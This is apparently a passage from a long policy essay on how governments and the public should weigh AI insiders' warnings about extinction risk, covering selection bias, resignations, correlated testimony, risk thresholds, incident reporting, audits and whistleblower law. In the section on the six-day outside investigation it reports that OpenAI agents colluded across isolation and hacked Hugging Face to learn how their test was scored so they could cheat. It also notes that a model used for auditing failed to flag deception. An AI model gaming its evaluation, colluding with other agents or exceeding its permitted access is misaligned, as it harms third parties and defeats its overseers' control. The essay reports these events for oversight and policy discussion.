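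In this example the right discount is about two-thirds, but we can calculate it only because we know what the other 80 people thought. In reality nobody knows how many capable people looked at the arguments, were unconvinced and went into other work. The example also assumes that everyone studied the question equally well. If the ten people at 20% got there because they studied it longest, discounting their estimate throws away the best information available. Selection can also make forecasters look calmer as a group, because a skilled forecaster who becomes very worried may leave forecasting for AI safety.

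Critics of the 5% figure also find it odd that so many people settle on one in 20 if honest estimates range from there to one in a million. These people may mean only "I can't rule this out", which would make the figure look more like a social compromise than a calculation. Outsiders who discount insiders' warnings also risk discounting twice, because some safety researchers have already lowered their own estimates to allow for the influence of the people around them.

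Expecting a discount could also lead people to exaggerate, as disclosure did in the coin-jar experiment. If readers always halve the community's numbers, someone who wants them to believe 10% has a reason to say 20%.

Outsiders can more safely discount how worried a community is than changes in its worry. Selection can explain why safety researchers start out more worried than other people, but it less easily explains why the same researchers would raise their estimates of the risk from 10% to 20% in a year, or lower them from 20% to 10%. Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite similar evidence from the stock market, where other researchers found that changes in analysts' ratings were more informative than the ratings themselves. An outsider who wants to learn from people selected for worry should therefore record each person's estimates over time and ask those whose estimates have changed what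 they saw.

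## Do resignations, forfeited shares and many voices add weight?

Jacob Coxon told Axios he no longer stood to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, because he had quit two months before any of his shares vested. Even Forlini, who thought Coxon's posts were too vague, counted this in his favour. Hubinger and other colleagues agreed with Coxon, which gave listeners a second reason to believe him, since several people seem less likely to be wrong than one.

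### What a sacrifice can show

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how an employer can pick out able applicants when everyone claims to be able. He showed that a degree can identify them even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to earn. A signal of this kind distinguishes sincere people from insincere ones only if it is easier for sincere people to send or benefits them more.

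Suppose a researcher who resigns with a public warning gives up shares worth $500,000 and gains fame and job offers worth $200,000 to him. If he didn't believe his warning, he would stay, because resigning would leave him $300,000 worse off. If he believed that his work endangered everyone, resigning would also give him a clear conscience, and he would go if that was worth more than $300,000 to him. His resignation therefore shows that he is sincere. But if the fame and job offers were worth $600,000, he would resign even if he didn't believe his warning, and outsiders couldn't tell from his resignation whether he was sincere.

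People who believe in the danger also give up slightly less when they forfeit shares, since the shares are worthless if everyone dies. If they put the chance of extinction at 10%, the shares are worth only about a tenth less to them.

A sacrifice can show that someone is honest, but it can't make them a better judge of the danger. In an earlier example, a warning from an insider who was always honest and right 80% of the time raised an outsider's estimate that the risk is high from 10% to 31%. Suppose the outsider instead thinks there is a 30% chance that he is a cynic who warns half the time whether or not the risk is high. His warning then raises her estimate only to 21%. If he gives up a fortune and convinces her that he is honest, her estimate should rise to 31%, but giving up a larger fortune shouldn't raise it further.

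In 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller believed so sincerely that Christ would return on 22 October that they left their crops in the fields.

A large sacrifice may show how strongly someone feels about a risk, but the strength of that feeling depends on values as well as beliefs. One researcher might leave over a 1% risk because he thinks nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives, while another who puts the risk at 30% might stay to work on safety. Outsiders therefore can't work out the probability of extinction from the value of the shares someone gave up.

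### Four resignations

Daniel Kokotajlo took the largest known financial risk. He worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising it, although he expected to lose vested shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreement, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. His refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere, because he expected to lose his shares when he made it.

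Kokotajlo also drew attention to the agreement, which outsiders could check because it was in writing. It was evidence of how OpenAI treated its critics, but not of how dangerous its models were.

Coxon's sacrifice is harder to assess. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff must stay for six before any shares vest. He kept his shares in OpenAI, which was also preparing to go public, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Because he accused both companies, anyone who thinks alarm hurts a company's value will see his OpenAI shares as a further sign of sincerity, while anyone who thinks fear is marketing will see them as a financial stake he kept.

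He also gained an enormous audience. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the episode, reports that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before he posted. He had evidently planned the publicity. Most people with a message would do the same, and it is hardly evidence of bad faith, but it means he could foresee being rewarded with attention.

Geoffrey Hinton gave up relatively little when he left Google in 2023. He was 75, with a long career behind him, and Axios notes that researchers who resigned from Google over safety had presumably already received their shares. He disclosed no secrets and said that Google had acted responsibly. The informative part was that, because of recent models, he had changed his mind about AI smarter than people being at least 30 years away.

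Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and published his letter to colleagues. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* quotes his warning that "the world is in peril", which he blamed on AI and a series of interconnected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he gave no example. Whatever he gave up by resigning, his letter gives outsiders almost no reason to change their estimate of extinction risk.

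### The missing documents

Critics faulted Coxon for the same vagueness. Forlini wanted screenshots, emails or an account of leaders ignoring a particular warning sign. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and feared that generalities would frighten the public into terrible policy.

One reply is that insiders can't share what they know. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter complaining that "broad confidentiality agreements" prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them (quoted in The Hill). Confidentiality would explain why Coxon published no emails, but not why he didn't describe in general terms which precautions he thought the labs were neglecting.

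A better reply is that he thinks the race itself is reckless, even if everyone in it follows the rules. He wasn't alleging misconduct, so the lack of a secret memo barely counts against him.

Coxon gave readers no documents they could judge for themselves, which limits what he can add. Readers could learn from the Pentagon Papers without trusting Daniel Ellsberg because they could judge the documents themselves.

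Forlini thinks his vagueness may make it easier for colleagues to speak up, since they wouldn't have to prove anything. That could bring out people who have been afraid to talk, but warnings that are easier to give are also weaker evidence.

### Who leaves and who stays

People who resign in protest are an unrepresentative sample of a lab's staff. Employees who leave contented rarely announce it publicly, and those who stay contented have even less reason to. If one in a thousand employees at a careful company of 10,000 found its work intolerable each year, the company would have ten protest resignations a year, and a journalist could make each one sound like a crisis.

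The rate of departures is more informative than any single departure, especially in a small group that knows the subject. Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety at OpenAI had left. Some may have left for ordinary reasons, but a careful company would seldom lose half of such a team so quickly.

Hubinger, Marks and Benton stayed at Anthropic and publicly supported most of what Coxon had said. They still see the company's evidence, and colleagues can contradict them if they misdescribe what people there believe. paddo argues that their support turned one man's claim into a disclosure. This is true of what people at the labs fear, but those people may all be making the same mistake about the danger itself.

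Outsiders can infer little just from someone staying at a lab. That person may think the danger is small, hope to reduce it from inside, or be waiting for their shares.

### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Many people doubt that anyone would keep building something he thought might kill his children. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Dario Amodei called for slower progress in September, his company was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market.

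The objection came up again on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

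In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) reports the organisers' more specific charges. They say Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

These charges could be true even if no one at Anthropic is lying about the danger. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, described a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". That would be a knowledge bias, and a leader who had it could sincerely warn of extinction.

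Labs usually reply that if they stopped, a rival would build the technology anyway. Suppose a company's leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 20% if only their rivals build superintelligence, and 18% if they take part too, because others copy their safety methods. They would have a reason to continue, even though they expected catastrophe almost one time in five. If they thought taking part sped up the race enough to raise the risk to 22%, they should stop. Their decision depends on how much they think they change the risk, so outsiders can't infer from it how large they think the risk is.

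Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI may put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can lower the risk from the whole industry by making its rivals compete on safety. He admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

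But Amodei also thinks that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise fits poorly with his argument about rivals, who would presumably carry on without Anthropic. His case must therefore depend heavily on his confidence that safety is achievable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

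Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", whereas Hubinger sees no clear plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei can therefore keep building AI without contradicting his stated beliefs. Outsiders shouldn't count the two men's warnings as support for the same forecast.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might be better off if they all slowed down but would lose by slowing down alone. If that is right, outsiders can judge a lab leader's sincerity better by whether he supports enforceable limits on all labs, including his own, and accepts outside checks than by whether he stops on his own. Someone who only wanted to sound responsible would praise caution in general but resist particular laws.

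Anthropic's record on this test is mixed. It promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have before any law required it. It also gave up its pledge to pause alone, which could mean that it sincerely thought a lone pause was useless or that it wanted to escape a constraint. Its lobbying matters more, because a company that blames the race should want rules that end it. But critics accuse Anthropic both of seeking regulation that benefits it and of weakening safety bills, so an outsider would have to examine each bill.

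Agreeing in public usually requires much less sacrifice than any of this. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours of its publication and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right." President Trump attacked the idea two days later, and neither man had defended it by the time Grech was writing. Musk had committed himself to nothing, but Altman had at least made a promise that people can check.

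Suppose sincere leaders in this position would keep building 70% of the time and insincere ones 98% of the time. An outsider who was 80% sure that a leader was sincere should then be about 74% sure if the leader keeps building. Critics often treat that choice as proof of insincerity, but it is only some evidence of it.

The objection is weaker still against most employees. A lab will soon replace an engineer who quits, and a safety researcher who fears extinction has an obvious reason to stay. Coxon, in a post that paddo quotes, said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build AI themselves. He was leaving because he rejected that reasoning and had no motive to flatter those who accept it, so his account is good evidence that they sincerely believe it.

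### How many witnesses are ten insiders?

If ten strangers in different streets report the same explosion, it almost certainly happened. Agreement among ten colleagues at an AI lab is weaker evidence because their opinions are less independent. They read the same test results, so one misleading test can mislead them all. Their employer may have hired them for similar views, and they talk every day, so one persuasive person's mistake can spread to the others.

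Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose *n* people each estimate the risk, their errors are typically the same size, and every pair has the same correlation. If one person's error has variance σ², the error in their average has variance

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The average of *m* independent people would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent witnesses that the group is worth:

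effective number of witnesses = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For ten insiders with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 10 divided by 5.5, or about 1.8. The table gives it for other groups.

| Number of insiders | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,224 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

However many insiders join, they count as at most 1/ρ independent voices, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand insiders count as no more than two independent ones.

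The correlation between insiders' warnings makes an enormous difference to what an outsider should believe. If one warning has a likelihood ratio of 4, ten independent warnings have a combined ratio of about a million. If the correlation is 0.5, ten warnings count as only about 1.8 independent ones, which as a rough rule gives a ratio of 4 to the power of 1.8, or about 12. An outsider who starts at 10% should then end up near 58% instead of near certainty. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of extinction, but it would have to be tiny for ten colleagues to count as anything like ten independent witnesses.

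She must also ask how the ten came to speak. paddo calls the replies to Coxon a "preference cascade", meaning that once others had spoken, people revealed beliefs they already held. In an information cascade, people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. The two can look identical on a social media feed, but she can sometimes tell them apart by checking what the speakers said a year earlier.

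The largest joint statement by insiders is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signers. They warned of a "real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down if necessary.

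By one count, which used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each workforce, the signers included 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Those who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree, since the letter had been public for only a day and the organisers seem to have focused on senior people.

Most of them sacrificed little by signing. Amodei had signed, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, as Axios reports. An employee who signs a statement his employer helped write is not an independent check on that employer.

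The signers also agreed on less than a reader might assume from their number. Leo Gao compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said people must coordinate to slow it down in order to survive. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Mowshowitz thinks the writers left the dangers vague on purpose so that more people would sign, and he approves. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the field's most pessimistic figures, called the result "softpedaling". An outsider can safely assume only that all 1,224 agreed with the mildest reading of what they signed.

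Kokotajlo became substantially more hopeful after the letter appeared, because it suggested that people might choose to slow down. This was a sensible way to use the letter, which is much stronger evidence of how people at the labs will behave than of the danger of AI.

### Reports of private fears

Some of the testimony is second-hand. In posts reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible". According to paddo, he also said that they express fear in private. If so, their public statements understate what they believe.

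Evidence weakens with each extra person who relays it. Suppose an executive judges correctly 80% of the time whether the risk is high or low, and a colleague reports the executive's view correctly 80% of the time. The report will match the truth only 68% of the time, when both are right or their errors cancel out. A report that the risk is high then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, so it should raise an outsider's probability that the risk is high from 10% to 19%. Hearing the same view directly from an honest executive should raise it to 31%.

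When such reports are wrong, they probably overstate how worried people at the labs are. A worried employee mostly talks to colleagues who are willing to discuss the danger, and an executive who wants to keep him may sound more worried with him than with others. Anyone trying to persuade the public also gains from saying that the people in charge secretly agree with him. A worried researcher would be more believable if he reported that his bosses privately think the danger is nonsense, since that would hurt his case.

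Private remarks can still reveal what a press office would remove, and outsiders can sometimes confirm them. According to paddo, Amodei told CNN a few days after Coxon resigned that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". This supports Coxon's account of what executives think, though Amodei's worry was already known. An outsider should also check whether several reports trace back to the same few conversations. Ten employees who heard one frightened executive at a meeting can confirm what the executive said, but they are still reporting only one person's judgment about AI.

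### Agreement between rivals, and disagreement among colleagues

Agreement among insiders counts for more when they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose 30 insiders warn of high risk, and the errors of any two people at the same lab have a correlation of 0.5. If all 30 work at one lab, they are worth about 1.9 independent witnesses. If they are split equally among three labs, and the correlation between people at different labs is 0.2, they are worth about 3.2.

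Rival companies see different internal results, and a lie that helps one will often hurt another. Fortune (2026) emphasized this in July, when people from fiercely competing companies signed the same letter. But all the labs might gain if investors believed AI was immensely powerful, so competition doesn't remove every motive to lie. The labs also share people and ideas. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Coxon worked at both within a few months.

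An independent academic can add much more weight than another insider. If ten insiders' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, an eleventh insider adds only about 0.015 of an independent witness. An academic whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add a full witness if he were as accurate as each of them. Even if his errors were typically twice as large because he had never seen an unreleased model, he would add a quarter of a witness, about 16 times as much as the eleventh insider. Few academics are that independent, since they read the labs' papers and send their students to work there.

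In 2023 the Center for AI Safety collected signatures for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Time reports that the signers included the lab leaders Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, as well as Hinton and hundreds of other scientists and experts. Their agreement is good evidence that the worry is not one company's invention. It is weak evidence of the size of the risk, because someone who put it at 1% could sign as readily as someone who put it at 50%.

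The same nonprofit's statement against Anthropic has even more varied signatories, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People this different are unlikely to share one bias, so their complaint about Anthropic's conduct carries more weight than one signed by the same number of people from a single community. Some have interests of their own, such as Thomas Wolf, whose company Hugging Face distributes open models. The signatories disagree widely about extinction, so outsiders can't treat their signatures as support for any particular estimate of p(doom).

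A petition also lists only the people who agreed to sign. An organiser who invites enough people can find a hundred eminent supporters for many claims, so an outsider would learn more from knowing how many refused and why.

Disagreement inside a lab can be as useful to an outsider as agreement. If ten colleagues all put the risk at 10%, they may have strong evidence, or they may have talked each other into it. If half say 2% and half say 30% after reading the same records, those records don't settle the question, and an outsider should find out what the two groups disagree about before deferring to either.

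## How should governments and the public act on odds they cannot check?

The chance that AI kills everyone is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to estimate. Whether a company may take that risk depends on what the people exposed to it will accept and who has the right to decide for them.

### The risks other industries may run

In September Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the company's next generation of aircraft had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. Inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept those odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

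According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one failure per billion flight hours of the kind that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. At that rate, a plane flying nonstop for ten years would have about a 1 in 11,400 chance of such a failure. Hubinger's 10% for the next decade is over 1,100 times higher, and it is for an outcome that would kill everyone, not just the people on one plane. Even if someone trusts him so little that she divides his figure by 100, the resulting 0.1% is still 11 times the plane's ten-year risk.

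No regulator could certify AI against a limit like that today. Aircraft engineers have an understanding of how planes fail and long accident records. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment researchers have neither. Navaie keeps only the principle behind the number: the worse and less reversible a failure would be, the stronger the evidence must be that it won't happen.

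A regulator, rather than Boeing, sets the aviation limit. Nobody has set one for AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* found that no developer had explicitly stated a level of risk it would not exceed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that companies mostly rely on capability thresholds instead, adding safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. These thresholds do not describe how likely anyone is to die. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looked for signs that one developer had asked the public or regulators what risk they would accept, found none, and scored it zero.

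### Who decides how much is too much

Insiders might claim some authority over this question too, and the philosophy of science offers them a little support. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid moral judgments, because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. A scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. She should demand far stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner asked how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves this.

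In the main reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should state probabilities and leave it to others to act on them. The same test results might justify giving a vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children, so no single level of confidence is the right threshold for accepting that the vaccine is safe. On this view, Hubinger's job as a scientist ends once he has given his 10% estimate.

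Rudner had already answered that settling on a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. That seems a little too quick, since a person can be 10% confident of something without first deciding that 10% is correct. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a better reason to doubt that scientists can provide a value-free number. Scientists make value judgments much earlier, when they choose methods and classify data, and people who see only the final figure can't undo those judgments.

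Her example is dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists studying rats had to decide whether borderline growths were cancers. Other scientists had to decide whether to assume that some dose was harmless. The experiment couldn't show this, because 50 rats at each dose were too few to detect one extra cancer per hundred rats. Countries that assumed a harmless dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't. If the first group is wrong, people get cancer, and if the second is wrong, industry bears needless costs.

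An AI lab makes a similar choice when it decides how much evidence to require before declaring a model dangerous. If it waits until it is nearly certain, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. Douglas argues that scientists are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of such errors, particularly since the public treats their statements as authoritative. Labs should therefore say which error they were trying harder to avoid.

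But this makes insiders responsible for value judgments that they are no better at making than other people. An engineer can tell passengers how likely an engine is to fail, but knowing about engines doesn't help her judge how much danger they should accept for a cheaper ticket. Insiders do know useful facts about the burdens of safety measures, such as how long a test takes or what a delay would hold up, and a government should ask for them. But they have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable, and they are a small group who would collect an unusually large share of the gains. An employee who thinks a 1% risk is unforgivable has no special authority either.

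Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found probabilistic risk analysis, likewise thought that the acceptable level of risk in his own industry depended on the public's attitudes and values, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) applies the point to AI, arguing that neither engineers nor self-certifying companies can set acceptable failure rates for high-risk systems, and that no major jurisdiction has yet set them.

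Most voters don't understand jet engines, but officials still set the safety limit for planes. Engineers then show whether a design meets it, so nobody needs to be good at both. The same division of work could answer an insider who objects that most voters don't understand AI. A harder problem is that an American regulator answers to only about 4% of the people an AI catastrophe would kill.

Opinion polls are some guide to what voters want. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found majorities in both parties for mandatory safety standards. It also found that 86% of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But wanting an off switch doesn't show how much risk someone would accept, or what they would give up to reduce it.

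### A decision that survives distrust

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an insider puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at 10%. An outsider discounts this tenfold, to 1%. A proposed safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk, leaving 0.9%. She can work out what the measure is worth with

expected deaths averted = people at risk × chance of catastrophe × share of the risk removed

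In a world of 8.2 billion people, this comes to 8.2 million lives. She then has to weigh those lives against the measure's downsides, including any deaths from delaying useful technology.

She can also calculate how large the risk must be for a measure to be worth its cost. The table shows this calculation for three measures, using only invented figures. The audits cost $10 billion, which is equivalent to 10,000 lives if the government could save a life elsewhere for $1 million.

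| Measure | Share of risk removed | Cost in lives | Worth it if the risk exceeds | How far she can discount 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | 1% | 10,000 | 0.012% | 820-fold |
| Slower releases | 10% | 500,000 | 0.061% | 160-fold |
| Ten-year pause | 50% | 20 million | 0.49% | 20-fold |

At 1%, all three are worth doing. At 0.1%, the pause would avert 4.1 million expected deaths but cause 20 million, so it is not worth doing, while the other two still clearly are. People whose estimates differ a hundredfold can therefore agree on audits, but they need to settle how far to trust the insider before they can agree on a long pause.

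The answer also depends on how much of the risk a measure removes, which the insider's 10% doesn't measure. If one country paused and a less careful developer elsewhere took the lead, the pause might increase the risk. In that case, the more dangerous AI is, the more harm the pause would do, so believing the insider would be a reason to oppose it.

Someone who would rather not start from an insider's number can use the 2030 figures for the risk of catastrophe from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which are 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Counting only the 820 million deaths that the panel's definition of a catastrophe requires, a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would avert about 66,000 expected deaths if progress is slow and 820,000 if it is rapid. Slower releases that reduced the risk by that much but led to 500,000 other deaths would be worth it only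 if progress is rapid. Insiders have an advantage in judging how fast progress will be, so their view on that could decide the matter even for an outsider who ignores their views on extinction.

### Objections to acting on a guess

A critic will say that calculations like these can justify almost any policy. Jeffrey noticed the same reasoning in Plato, where Socrates defends looking for knowledge even if he is unlikely to find it. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort, the search is worthwhile even when the chance of success is about one in 1,000. Pascal's argument for believing in God works the same way. An advocate who counted a hundred billion billion future people could claim that removing a one-in-a-trillion risk was worth 100 million lives.

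The example avoids the worst of this by counting only people now alive. It also doesn't rely on extremely small probabilities. According to Douglas, American regulators limit the lifetime cancer risk from some chemicals to one in a million. The lowest figure in the table is about 120 times higher. Critics are right that nobody has a reliable method for estimating the risk, but officials don't need a precise forecast. They need to judge only whether the risk is above or below 0.06%, and judging it to be below is also a forecast.

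Invented probabilities are more worrying in the formula's third term. Advocates of a measure should have to explain how it would prevent a catastrophe and why it is more likely to prevent one than to cause one.

The two camps also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes the investor Marc Andreessen's view that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof and that untestable ones amount to religious speculation. Yampolskiy replies that developers must show their technology is safe, both when they release it and for as long as it runs. Rudner's argument suggests that the burden should depend on the decision. Weak evidence of danger is enough to justify making a company report its accidents, because little is lost if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Banning the technology would require much stronger evidence.

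False alarms can also kill people. If AI would speed up the discovery of treatments, some patients will die during a delay because those treatments come too late. Advocates of caution often call delay reversible, which is true for society but not for those patients. Their better reply is that these deaths should count against delay, and that extinction would also prevent every future cure. Lawmakers can limit the damage from a false alarm by making a restriction expire unless they vote to renew it. They should also expect people to take the next warning less seriously after one.

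Rules can protect the companies that ask for them. An audit that costs $5 million is trivial for a trillion-dollar company but could ruin a start-up. California's SB 53 partly addresses this problem. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that the law requires every developer of frontier models to publish a report on each new model but reserves some heavier duties for "large" developers. A government could also pay for audits itself or charge companies in proportion to their revenue. Incumbents would probably still have some advantage, which governments should count among the rules' drawbacks.

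### What companies must report

Not having to rely on an insider's word is better than discounting it. An outsider may doubt an insider because she can't see his evidence, because he may not say what he believes, or because he may be a poor judge. No single check addresses all three problems.

Incident reporting gives outsiders some of the evidence. According to Brookings, SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* adds that developers must send the office a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

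Officials get much more information under the law than the public does. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, although the state can share them with legislators and the federal government. The reports must include what happened and when, but the firm mentions no duty to report the number of test runs, so officials may lack that figure too.

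The 15 days also start only when a company discovers the incident. The Decoder reports that after its agents' first problematic behaviour in July, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had hacked Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

SB 53 also forbids developers from lying about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. This addresses whether developers are sincere, but it will work better on statements that someone can check against records than on forecasts of extinction.

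### What six days inside OpenAI established

Outside evaluators can examine evidence that a company would never publish. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and in more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

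About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face could see the break-in from its own side, but the transcripts also showed the motive. The agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored so that they could cheat, rather than to steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of those active on the message board at the time quickly joined in. More reassuringly, Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

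The investigators could also test whether OpenAI had shown them enough. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied far more. They then took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They still had to take OpenAI's word that nobody had redacted the transcripts, though they saw no sign of redaction.

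The investigators could not answer the questions that bear most on catastrophic risk. The seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good. The review period ended on 13 July, but agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that. The investigators also couldn't run new tests on the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

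METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, though METR says that, apart from exceptions it marks, nothing important to METR's conclusions was removed. METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. Air-crash investigators don't have this concern because they don't depend on airlines to invite them.

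There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule that out. Outside access should make an auditor independent of the company, but relying on the company's AI takes away part of that independence.

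Outside checking is rare in published safety research too. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample was small, and only one person assessed it, but even the upper end of the margin of error puts the share of papers citing such a check at 28%.

California makes developers say whether they used outside evaluators, but that doesn't tell readers how much the evaluators saw. The EU has gone further. Its powers under Article 93 of the AI Act took effect in August 2026, and The Next Web reported that month that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers internal testing. If they are right, the Commission may have the least power over unreleased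 models, which are also the ones outsiders know the least about.

### Protecting people who speak, and asking those who don't

Whistleblower laws make it safer for employees to say what they believe, and can also lead them to disclose evidence. SB 53 strengthens protection for employees who report AI safety violations, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). There is no equivalent federal law. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes current protection as a patchwork of state laws written for other industries.

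The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let employees take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Legisletter's *S. 1792* says employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. AIWI approves of the bill's "reasonable belief" standard, under which an honest mistake wouldn't cost employees their protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites the alleged use of restrictive agreements, like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign, as a reason for the bill.

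The bill has sponsors from both parties, but in June 2026 it was still in the committee that received it in May 2025. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again. It covers security vulnerabilities and violations, so it might do little for someone like Coxon, who thought the race was reckless even when everyone in it obeyed the rules.

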